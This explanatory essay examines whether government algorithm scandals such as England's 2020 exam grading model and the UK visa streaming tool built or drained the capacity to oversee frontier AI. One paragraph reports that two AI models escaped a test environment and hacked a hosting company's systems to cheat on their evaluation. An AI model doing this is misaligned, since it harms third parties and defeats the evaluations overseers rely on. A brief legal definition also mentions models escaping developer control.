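# Did government algorithm scandals build or drain the capacity to oversee frontier AI?

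## What the scandals were, and what overseeing a frontier model requires

Between about 2013 and 2021, governments in several wealthy democracies used software to make or influence decisions about individuals, and got many of them wrong. In England, a formula lowered some pupils' grades in their school-leaving exams. The British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality. Agencies in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States falsely accused benefit claimants of fraud or billed them for debts they did not owe. Journalists, campaigners and courts exposed these systems, and in January 2021 the Dutch cabinet resigned over one of them.

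The same governments now face a different task. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell AI models that can draft a legal letter or break into a computer network, and public bodies in London, Brussels and Sacramento are trying to check those models for dangers. Observers disagree about whether the scandals prepared governments for this work or made it harder. Some say that by the time powerful models arrived, legislatures had passed laws, agencies had trained auditors and voters had learned to distrust official software. Others say the scandals left paperwork, nervous officials and rules aimed at the wrong technology.

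Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, offer support for both accounts in their discussion of British policing, where facial recognition and crime prediction caused alarm early. They argue that this alarm was productive because policing became a "proving ground", and the effort to make its algorithms accountable shaped the frameworks that the wider public sector now relies on. But most of their paper warns about those same frameworks, whose safeguards are designed for tools built for a single task. Both claims can be true, since a scandal can produce a sound institution that later proves a poor fit for a new technology. The answer may therefore differ from one law or office to the next.

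The lesson of the scandals also depends on what caused them. Cambridge Blog's *robogovt how should we regulate automated government decision making* (2025) blames deliberate choices by politicians and public servants, who bought faulty technology and used it on vulnerable people. If so, part of the lesson still applies when the technology changes, since a minister can make the same bad choice about a chatbot. But that lesson is about governments as users of software. Judicial review, a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, can cover a benefits agency but does not ordinarily cover a private company's decision to release a model.

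### From fixed formulas to frontier models

An automated decision system is software, from a fixed formula to machine learning, that makes or steers an official decision about a person. In machine learning, the software derives its rules from past data instead of having a programmer write them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses a similar test. It covers any system that assists or replaces human judgement, whatever the technique, even if an official makes the final decision. It excludes plain calculations and clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18.

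That exclusion is harder to apply than it looks. Australia's Robodebt scheme for detecting welfare overpayments spread a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The arithmetic was simple, but it replaced an official's judgement about whether the person owed anything, so Robodebt belongs among the automated decision systems.

Several of the other systems were just as simple.

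| Dates | Place | System | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Michigan, United States | MiDAS, for unemployment benefit fraud | Coded rules |
| From 2013, exposed in 2019 | Netherlands | Risk profiles for childcare benefit | Self-learning algorithm |
| 2014–2020 | Netherlands | SyRI, for welfare fraud | Linked records and an undisclosed risk model |
| 2015–2020 | United Kingdom | Visa sorting tool | Risk ratings that drew on nationality |
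| 2016–2020 | Australia | Robodebt | Fixed formula |
| 2019 | San Francisco, United States | City ban on official use of facial recognition | Machine learning |
| 2020 | England | Exam grading | Statistical formula |

Robodebt ended with a $1.8 billion settlement after a federal court ruled it unlawful, as Moynihan recounts in *Robodebt*. The Dutch childcare case is the clearest exception to the pattern of simple formulas. Rights for Children's *Public sector ‘AI’ fail* dates the algorithm to 2013, and Heikkilä reported that it was self-learning, which came out in 2019.

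For placing such systems, the most useful scheme comes from Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. They distinguish five kinds:

- hand-coded systems, which follow rules that people wrote;
- glass-box systems, which learn their rules from data but leave them open to expert inspection;
- black-box systems, whose learned rules even experts cannot usefully read;
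- general-purpose systems, which adapt a broadly trained model, usually one that an outside company built;
- agentic systems, which use such a model to pursue goals through a series of actions.

A hand-coded rule can discriminate. For example, a rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months may shut out women who took maternity leave. People don't need machine learning expertise to discover this kind of discrimination.

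A general-purpose model is an AI model that can be directed to many tasks, usually by instructions in ordinary language. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines it in nearly the same way, as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the company brings it to market.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because that group keeps changing, a statute needs a firmer definition. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and any later modification. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

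SB 53 also addresses harms very different from those of the scandals. It defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage to property. The model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Robodebt also cost a great deal of money, but the cost built up over years of decisions about individual people. An official can look for wrongful decisions in a sample of files, but there are no files on a catastrophe that has not happened yet, so the evidence has to come from tests.

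### What a public body needs in order to check one

Oversight capacity consists of the legal powers, skilled staff, access to models, money and political support that a public body needs to check AI.

A regulator first needs legal powers, because without them the rest of oversight depends on the companies' goodwill. It must be able to require pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, and prompt reports when something goes wrong. It also needs some means of halting a model that turns out to be unsafe. The EU now has most of these powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's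 AI Office says it prefers technical dialogue with companies and keeps these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It used the mildest of them on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California relies mainly on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Breaches bring civil penalties.

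The United Kingdom has the weakest powers of the three. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, tests frontier models before release but cannot compel a company to hand one over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving it that power would take legislation. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government announced plans in October 2026 that include legislative changes and new incident response for AI security threats.

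An event in July 2026 shows why incident reports matter. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Act already required companies to report serious incidents with their most advanced models, but the Commission could not yet enforce this duty.

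Skilled staff can design a test, run it and tell whether the result means anything. An auditor who can trace a benefits rule through a database does not necessarily know how to test whether a model could help someone break into a bank. The EU took up its new powers with an evaluation unit of 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI, by contrast, has no power to demand access, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing leading technical specialists into government and finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models.

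Access used to mean getting a formula or a list of risk factors from a reluctant ministry. With a frontier model, it means running the model, preferably before its public release, and sometimes examining its internals. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the EU's evaluations may extend to source code and that the AI Office may commission outside experts to carry them out. AISI's voluntary arrangement proved fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had completed their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days.

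Oversight requires money for salaries and for the computing time that large tests use. AISI pays less than private employers, so it relies partly on the appeal of the work to recruit staff. Funding labelled "AI assurance" does not necessarily pay for oversight. The British government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports new technology for commercial testers and certifiers, which may eventually help a regulator but does not pay public officials to test models this year.

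Political support decides whether an office can use its capacity when a company or a foreign government objects. The 17 days without access had a political cause, unrelated to the quality of AISI's tests. In November 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents while civil society groups pressed EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The scandals could plausibly have helped most with political support, by teaching the public that official assurances about software can be false. It is less clear that anger at a tax office turns into support for inspecting an AI company in San Francisco.

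### What would count as evidence

Carry-over means a person, budget, power, method or legal rule that can be shown to have passed from overseeing government algorithms to overseeing general-purpose models. Good evidence would be a named official who investigated a benefits algorithm and later took a post testing frontier models, or a published transfer of money from one programme to the other. A statute qualifies if a legislature extended it to general-purpose models, and a method qualifies if testers of those models adopted a procedure developed for government systems. A minister's speech that mentions Robodebt does not qualify, and neither does a shared vocabulary of "transparency" and "accountability".

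California is a good test of the standard. The official digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* notes that existing law requires the Department of Technology to inventory every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or propose to use. The same department must now review the definition of a frontier model. The legislature's findings in SB 53 rest on a working group on frontier models, a report to the governor on the same subject and the growing abilities of the models. They do not mention wrongful decisions by government software. Giving both jobs to one department is evidence of carry-over only if the people or methods behind the inventory can be shown to serve the new review as well.

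OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, after every scandal in the table and before most of the laws and offices that now deal with frontier models. AISI opened a year after ChatGPT and three years after England's exam grading affair. Anything governments built after 2022 therefore has at least two possible causes, the scandals and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT is the more obvious one. Separating these causes takes more than the order of events. It requires looking at what already existed in November 2022, what happened to it afterwards, and what reasons legislators and ministers gave at the time.

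Rystrøm and colleagues write that the Dutch benefits scandal "spurred an explosion of work" on AI in government, and that ChatGPT introduced a very different class of system shortly after the standard literature had formed. Of the 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 that they examined, 11 explicitly studied general-purpose systems in practice and none studied agents. Selecting papers by citations disadvantages recent work, so the wider literature probably covers these systems somewhat better. Still, the scandal seems to have produced expertise that lagged behind the technology. They also found that 41% of the papers drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported, which is a reason to be cautious about lessons on "AI" drawn from a single benefits system.

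The other mistake is to ignore what would have happened without the scandal, which can make either the favourable or the unfavourable account look stronger than it is. Burdensome paperwork shows that a scandal drained capacity only if the staff who fill in the forms would otherwise have been working on frontier models. The favourable account is harder to defend because bodies like AISI now exist in ten other countries, including France and Japan, neither of which has a case in the table. If governments built the same institution without such a scandal, then a scandal was not necessary for building it. However, the ten are not independent evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that British officials often helped to set them up, so several may result from one decision in London, which itself needs explaining.

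## England's exam grading algorithm of 2020

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's GCSE and A-level exams in England because of the coronavirus. Pupils take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and universities use A-level results to select students. Ministers still wanted every pupil to receive a grade, and wanted the national spread of grades to resemble that of earlier years. They gave the job to Ofqual, England's exam regulator, which built a statistical model. The A-level grades it produced were withdrawn after four days.

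### How the model set a grade

Ofqual described the method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report published on the day of the A-level results. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers compare pupils more accurately than they predict grades. The predictions were generous. Teachers proposed the top A-level grade, A*, for 13.9% of entries, compared with the 7.7% that earned it in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a pupil would do on a good day.

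For roughly four in five A-level entries, the model then did not use the teacher's grade. It calculated how many of each grade a school should get in a subject and assigned them to students in rank order.

It started from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, expressed as the share of pupils who got each grade or better. It then adjusted those shares for the ability of the 2020 class. To do this, the exam boards sorted pupils nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE score and calculated how often pupils in each band had gone on to get each A-level grade. From these national rates they made one prediction for the school's earlier classes and another for its 2020 class. The difference between the two showed how much stronger or weaker the new class was. For each grade, the formula was:

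P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade or better, p is the predicted share for those past pupils, q is the predicted share for the 2020 class, and P is the share the class will receive. The factor r is the proportion of pupils with a usable GCSE record in the past classes or the 2020 class, whichever is lower. If nobody has a record, r is zero and the school gets its old results again.

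Finally, the model placed every pupil on a national scale with 100 marks per grade, using the pupil's rank and the school's predicted grade distribution. The exam boards set the grade boundaries on this scale so that the national results were close to the national prediction.

Suppose a class of 20 is at a school where 60 pupils took the subject in the previous three years. None of them got an A* and three got an A. Every pupil has a GCSE record, so r is 1. The 2020 class matches the earlier ones, except that Maya, whose GCSE results put her in the top tenth of the country, replaces a pupil from the fifth band. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, 36.1% of pupils in the top band got an A*, against 0.5% in the fifth. Her place in the class therefore raises its predicted share of A* grades by 35.6 ÷ 20, or 1.8 percentage points.

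| Grade | Past pupils with this grade or better | Predicted for 2020 | Pupils given this grade by the model | Pupils given this grade by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1.8% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 5% | 8.6% | 2 | 3 |
| B | 25% | 28.4% | 4 | 5 |
| C | 60% | 62.0% | 6 | 7 |
| D | 85% | 85.7% | 5 | 3 |
| E | 95% | 95.1% | 2 | 1 |
| U (fail) | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Each pupil makes up 5% of this class, and the model awards an A* only if the predicted share of A*s is at least half of that, or 2.5%. The predicted share is 1.8%, so nobody gets one. Maya's teacher ranked her first and predicted an A*, but she gets an A. She has about 590 marks on the national scale and an A* starts at 600, so only a lower national boundary could raise her grade.

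Her GCSE record does raise two classmates' grades, the second-ranked pupil's from a B to an A and the sixth-ranked pupil's from a C to a B. The pupil ranked last gets a failing grade without sitting the exam, because 5% of earlier pupils failed it. Of the 20 pupils, 13 end up one grade lower than their teacher predicted.

Small classes were wholly or partly exempt from this treatment. Ofqual measured class size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry for the past years, an average that is closer to the smaller number. Below 5, Ofqual used the teacher's grades. Between 5 and 15, it blended them with the model's grades, and above 15 it used only the model's. Maya's class scores 30. A class of 5 with 15 predecessors would score 7.5, and the teacher's grades would count for three quarters of the result.

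Ofqual had a sound reason for the exemption, since no formula can reliably predict the results of three or four pupils. But teachers had graded generously, so exempt pupils had an advantage. In Latin, 72% of schools had so few pupils that the teachers' grades stood, and the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In mathematics, where classes are large, it was 0.4 points higher. The share of entries graded A or above rose by 4.7 points at fee-charging independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain part of that gap, although changes in results differ somewhat between types of school in any year.

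### The results and their withdrawal

When the A-level results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had submitted, or about 281,000 out of 718,000. It had raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 entries lost two or more. The teachers' predictions had been generous, and even after the reductions 27.6% of entries received an A or better, 2.4 percentage points more than in 2019.

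Nobody can know what pupils would have scored in 2020, so Ofqual tested the model on 2019, when exams took place, and checked how often it reproduced the real grade.

| A-level subject | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| German | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

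The figures for languages understate the accuracy of the system Ofqual ran, because the test left out the special treatment of small classes. In another respect, all the figures in the table overstate accuracy, because they are based on the assumption that schools ranked their pupils correctly. In 2020, teachers ranked pupils by judgement, often remotely during a lockdown.

Ofqual argued that this accuracy was similar to that of ordinary marking, where two examiners may well give the same script different grades. That is fair as a statement about averages, but a pupil who loses a grade to a strict examiner can ask for another examiner to read the script. In 2020 there was no script to read again, and a pupil like Maya had lost her grade because of the results of pupils she did not know.

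On 15 August, Ofqual published criteria for using mock exam results in appeals and then retracted them, according to a question at a House of Commons Education Committee hearing. A withdrawal notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to award the teachers' grades to 17 August. Pupils eventually received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

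### The statistics regulator's review

After the Royal Statistical Society raised concerns about the quality and trustworthiness of the models, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which supervises official statistics in Britain, opened a review. The resulting report, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, published in March 2021, covers England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, each of which had its own exam regulator and model. Reviewers met the four regulators and read the public documents. They followed the process from the ministers' first instructions to the planned appeals and compared it with the Code of Practice for Statistics, whose principles are trustworthiness, quality and value. They declined to judge whether any regulator had performed well or badly, and legal compliance was outside their remit.

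They found that the teams had acted with honesty and integrity under severe time pressure. But the regulators had placed great confidence in a model's ability to predict a single grade for every pupil while also holding national standards steady, and they had not fully explained its limits. They published full details of the method only on results day, partly because publishing earlier might have influenced the grades that teachers submitted. They consulted exam specialists, but there was never much consensus among professional statisticians in support of the method.

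The most useful finding is that the regulators checked for unfairness across large groups but did little to examine individual results before release. They found that the gaps between groups had not widened, and they expected appeals to deal with anomalous individual results. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought that complaints about pupils whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions were foreseeable, and that quality checks should have explored such cases.

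Maya's class shows how both observations can be true. An average over thousands of pupils can look stable even when the formula gives an unusual pupil an unfair grade, and the group check would not find her. A bias audit, which checks whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others, would miss her for the same reason.

### Algorithm, instruction or governance

Many people blamed the algorithm itself. Byline Times' *Exams Watchdog Boss Flouted Concerns on Algorithm Bias* (2020), published on the day of the reversal, accused Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, of ignoring his own advice. Taylor also chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's advisory body on data ethics, and had signed off its report on how biased data can lead algorithms to reinforce discrimination. The charge has some force, because a model that starts from a school's past results carries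 forward any disadvantage that shaped them, even if it adds none of its own.

Yet a better algorithm would not have helped much. Ofqual tried 11 approaches for A levels and published accuracy figures for all of them in four subjects. In each subject, at least one other approach was more accurate than the chosen model, but never by more than 2.2 percentage points. Ofqual preferred its model partly because it was practical to run and because its accuracy depended less on a school's social mix.

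The figures suggest that the downgrades came from the instruction to return grades to the 2019 level, rather than from the choice of formula. Teachers had proposed an A or better for 37.7% of entries, compared with 25.2% awarded in 2019. Any method that closed this gap had to take away a third of those proposed grades, with no exam papers to justify which ones. A different formula would have changed which pupils lost them.

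This is close to Taylor's own account. In September 2020 he told MPs that the model was unlikely ever to have succeeded (Tes, *Ofqual*, 2020). After leaving Ofqual, he developed the argument in an essay, *Is the algorithm working for us?* (Taylor, 2021). According to the publisher's summary, the algorithm was unbiased and did its assigned task, but the task was unfair. The Independent quotes him as writing that the mistakes "were made by humans, not machines".

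His account of the model is persuasive, but it also suits the people who built it. The chair of the House of Commons Education Committee summed up Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv", and Taylor replied that Ofqual fully accepted its share of responsibility. That share was considerable, because although ministers asked for a familiar national pattern of grades, Ofqual decided how to spread it across schools and how large a class had to be before the teacher's grades stopped counting.

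The Institute for the Future of Work examined how government departments had worked together and complained that the Department for Education had gone ahead despite warnings of unequal effects. It also named Taylor's two posts as a conflict that closer cooperation would have exposed. He was the person best placed to raise an ethical objection from outside, but he was also running the organisation he would have had to challenge. Ofqual asked outside experts to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which Taylor published after critics attacked its terms, according to FE Week's *The interview Roger Taylor*.

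Even who had decided to drop the model was unclear. A statement from the department implied that Ofqual had, yet Taylor felt obliged to demand publicly that the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stop taking credit for the decision.

The instruction meant that any model was going to cause trouble, and weak governance meant that the trouble came as a surprise on results day. The failure of all four British models fits this reading, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the models, though different in design, shared the same basic idea and were built under similar instructions.

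### The fear of another backlash

The Office for Statistics Regulation also feared that the risk of a public backlash would make public bodies less willing to use statistical models, and that useful work would suffer. It cited Williamson as an example, who told Parliament in January 2021 that "we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

This is thin support for a claim about the whole public sector. Williamson was speaking about the same exams five months after the failure, when it would have been reckless for an education secretary to promise another grading algorithm. The reviewers had interviewed exam regulators and read documents about exams, which did not show how staff at a hospital trust or a tax office viewed models. They also described the use of such models in government as increasing. Their worry is best read as a forecast, and confirming it would take a count of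 models in use before and after 2020, or records of projects that officials dropped for fear of bad publicity.

Some of that caution would also have been useful. The same review advises ministers that a statistical model may not be the best way to meet their need, and an official who abandons an unsuitable model for fear of the public has still made the right decision. Reluctance to use models is also not in itself a loss of oversight capacity. It could lead to one if departments that build fewer models also employ fewer people who know how to test them, but the review contains no evidence on staffing.

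The episode's demonstrable legacy is mostly advice. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* lists 40 lessons for people who build models. Its five recommendations are joint leadership from the government's heads of analysis and digital services, a directory of guidance, new guidance on testing whether the public will accept a model, clear accountability between the minister who orders a model and the team that builds it, and consultation with the National Statistician. Much of this is sensible, and the advice to define who is accountable for what addresses a central problem in the 2020 failure. But a department could ignore all of it without breaking the law, and none of the five recommendations would allow anyone to inspect a model against a department's wishes or stop its use. The EU, by contrast, later classified the grading of students as a high-risk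 use in its AI Act.

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed the affair on a "mutant algorithm", and the public remembered the phrase. It made millions of people aware that government software could harm them, which may count as political support for oversight. But it also misled them about the cause, because "mutant" implies an accident. Ofqual's model did almost exactly what its designers intended, and they had tested it on the previous year's results before they used it.

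## The UK visa sorting tool and the limits of a case settled out of court

The Home Office suspended its visa sorting tool on 7 August 2020, six days before the A-level results came out. The tool had been in use since 2015. A lawsuit ended its use, but no court heard the case, and the law on such tools barely changed.

### How the tool rated applicants

Staff called the visa sorting tool the streaming tool. An assistant entered a visa application, and the software used a series of yes/no questions to rate it green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. An official then decided whether to grant the visa. Bolt (2017), then chief inspector of borders, described this process in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*. The Croydon office's figures for visit visas in January and February 2017 show how differently officials treated the three groups.

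| Rating | Daily target per official | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 51.4% |

These targets allowed roughly six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Managers had to check any decision to refuse a green application or grant a red one, but seldom looked at decisions that matched the colour. Bolt warned that officials might unconsciously favour evidence that fitted the rating, and that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool".

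The refusal rates cannot show whether it did, because an accurate tool would also rate the weakest applications red. Among people applying to settle in the UK, Croydon granted 72% of red applications and 63% of amber ones, so officials were not simply following the colour rating. EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes a 2020 inspection that reached a similar view of red cases. The inspectors were less sure that officials considered every green application on its merits, since Croydon was by then approving 99.5% of them.

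The visa sorting tool used nationality under an exception in the Equality Act 2010. The Act treats nationality as part of race, but lets a minister authorise closer examination of visa applicants from particular countries. The Home Office kept a secret list of such countries. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), applicants from a listed country automatically got a red rating, and an unlisted nationality could still push an application towards amber or red.

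### The alleged feedback loop

A country could join the list if its nationals had a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying, working without permission and being refused a visa. Red ratings could therefore lead to refusals that justified further red ratings.

Suppose the Home Office receives 1,000 applications a year from each of countries A and B, all of similar quality, and lists any country with more than 60 adverse events. Officials refuse 36 of every 1,000 green-rated applications, as in Croydon, and 100 of every 1,000 red-rated ones. Country A has one bad year for overstaying.

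| Year | Country | Rating | Refusals | Overstays | Adverse events | Listed next year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Green | 36 | 30 | 66 | Yes |
| 1 | B | Green | 36 | 20 | 56 | No |
| 2 | A | Red | 100 | 20 | 120 | Yes |
| 2 | B | Green | 36 | 20 | 56 | No |
| 3 | A | Red | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 3 | B | Green | 36 | 20 | 56 | No |

In year 3 nobody from country A overstays, but its refusals alone keep it on the list. Country B still has 20 overstayers and is not listed. If the Home Office had counted only what visitors did after arriving, the two countries would have been level in year 2.

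The threshold and the red refusal rate here are illustrative, because the Home Office kept the real workings secret. Croydon's actual refusal rate for red applications was 514 in 1,000, but much of that may be because those applications were weaker. The loop would occur even if the rating itself caused only part of the difference in refusal rates. It would also occur without prejudiced officials, since someone with 18 minutes will find more forged bank statements, and more innocent discrepancies, than someone with six. Measuring the effect would require a trial in which officials judged the same files with the colours hidden or swapped.

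### The claim and the settlement

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, applied for judicial review in June 2020, together with Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal cases about technology. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) sets out the main grounds. One was direct race discrimination, contrary to sections 13 and 29 of the Equality Act. The minister's authorisation covered only closer examination of an application, but the claimants argued that the ratings also influenced the result. The other was irrationality, which means that a public body has acted outside the range of reasonable responses. The claimants said it was irrational for a system to rate people as risky because it had done so before.

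To support the first ground, Foxglove cited Bolt's inspection as saying that the tool had become a de facto decision-making tool. Bolt had described that only as a risk, and a court would probably have examined the discrepancy at a hearing.

*Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) quotes a letter that government lawyers sent to the claimants on 3 August. The lawyers wrote that the home secretary, Priti Patel, would suspend the tool while her department redesigned the process, but that this did not mean she "accepts the allegations in your claim". They attributed the timing to the low number of applications during the pandemic and invited the claimants to withdraw. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory.

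The lawsuit succeeded in stopping the tool. EIN reported JCWI's statement that the decision "effectively concedes the claim". Monckton Chambers called the case the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system, but a Dutch court had ruled against SyRI six months earlier.

The case left no precedent. In English law a precedent is the reasoning by which a court decides a case, and lower courts must follow it in later ones. When the parties settle, no judge finds the facts or interprets the statute, so there is no reasoning to follow. No court has decided whether the minister's authorisation covered the red ratings, or whether the loop was unlawful. Another department could build a similar tool and argue both points from the beginning. When Lord Sales, a justice of the Supreme Court, mentioned the visa tool in a lecture to government lawyers, *AI and Public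 Law* (Sales, 2025), he cited JCWI's press release as his source.

### Nationality returns

The Home Office first replaced the tool with four questions that ignored nationality. They covered previous travel, employment, length of stay and the cost of the trip relative to income. Applications that met three of the four conditions went to junior officials, and the rest went to more senior ones. In October 2021 the department brought back a list of nationalities under a ministerial authorisation. A month later it automated part of the process and renamed it the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

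Bolt's successor, Neal, examined CARS in *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023). He found 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to senior officials. None relied on nationality alone, but some were broad. One flagged applicants of a particular nationality who sought six-month visas at a particular application centre, because about 6% of those who fitted the profile had claimed asylum after getting a visa.

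Refusals still help decide which countries are on the list, but only those for false statements or deception now count, alongside asylum claims. This is an improvement, because a forged document is better evidence of risk than an official's doubts. But part of the feedback loop may remain. In one week, Croydon staff found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications that CARS had sent for extra checks. This suggests that the checks work, but also that countries whose applicants are checked more will tend to keep a higher recorded rate of deception.

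Managers told Neal's inspectors that the lawsuit had made them reconsider their approach. Every official risk profile now had a written equality assessment, and one manager described the process as "legally bulletproof". Neal judged that the department was, on balance, meeting its equality duties. But 10 of the 45 assessments were overdue for review. Inspectors read 10 assessments closely and found that five cited Wikipedia. One office also kept unofficial risk profiles, with no equality assessments, in a shared notebook.

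The settlement thus made the Home Office more careful about discrimination and better at defending its use of nationality. Managers hoped eventually to write the extra scrutiny of some nationalities into the Immigration Rules. Ministers have since used those rules more bluntly, with a policy that needs no algorithm. On 26 March 2026 the UK began refusing student visas to nationals of Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan, as Faegre Drinker's *5 March 2026 Statement of Changes* (2026) explains.

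### What the Court of Appeal required of the police

Four days after the visa tool's suspension, another campaigner, Edward Bridges of Cardiff, won the kind of court judgment that JCWI had not obtained. *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) concerned live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. South Wales Police had used it about 50 times since 2017 and had scanned perhaps 500,000 faces. Bridges had been near the cameras twice. He lost in the High Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds of appeal.

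The judges held that the police had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, which breached the right to private life. The force's data protection assessment was defective because it wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe that right. The force also had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, which broke the public sector equality duty, a requirement that public bodies consider how their policies may affect different groups.

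The police lost on the equality duty because they had not checked whether the software was biased. The judges did not find that it was, and they accepted that its use on those two occasions was proportionate. The duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision and doesn't guarantee a fair result. But the Court of Appeal also restated that a public body cannot delegate the duty, that the duty continues for as long as the policy does, and that a body without the relevant evidence must get it.

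This matters a great deal for technology bought from outside suppliers. In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, the civil liberties group that supported Bridges, notes that the manufacturer had not given access to information about its system. After the ruling, a buyer can no longer use a supplier's secrecy as an excuse for not checking for bias. A police force can still run its own bias audit, for example by testing the cameras on volunteers and comparing error rates between groups.

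Regulators took five years to turn this into routine inspection. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published its first audit of police facial recognition in August 2025. It covered Gwent Police and neighbouring South Wales Police, the force that Bridges had sued. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, reports the results for five forces a year later. The forces accepted all 107 of the ICO's recommendations at least in part. Their compliance was inconsistent, and checks for accuracy and bias were among the areas that needed work.

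Essex Police offers the best sign that the checks can change what a force does. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its cameras after a study found they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. It did so before the ICO arrived to audit it. A less encouraging case came to light in December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (ICO, 2025), the ICO complained that it had only just learned of past bias in the software that forces across the UK use to search the Police National Database. The ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police throughout.

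### Later Home Office tools and the 2025 Act

Disclosure has improved unevenly since 2020. The UK government now runs an algorithm register, a public list describing the algorithms its departments use, and has announced an entry for CARS. Departments are supposed to publish an entry for any tool that significantly influences decisions about people, with exemptions for matters such as national security.

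Two newer Home Office tools were missing from the register in June 2026. Both use language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in asylum cases. One summarises applicants' interviews and the other finds and summarises information about their home countries. Open Rights Group's *The use of artificial intelligence tools by government* (2026), a legal opinion by barristers, notes that 9% of the interview summaries in a pilot were inaccurate. The department put the interview tool into full use in April 2026. It does not tell applicants about either tool, and has refused to reveal the written instructions it gives the model, according to the Open Rights Group. An asylum seeker may never learn that a faulty summary influenced the decision, whereas Foxglove knew which tool it was suing over.

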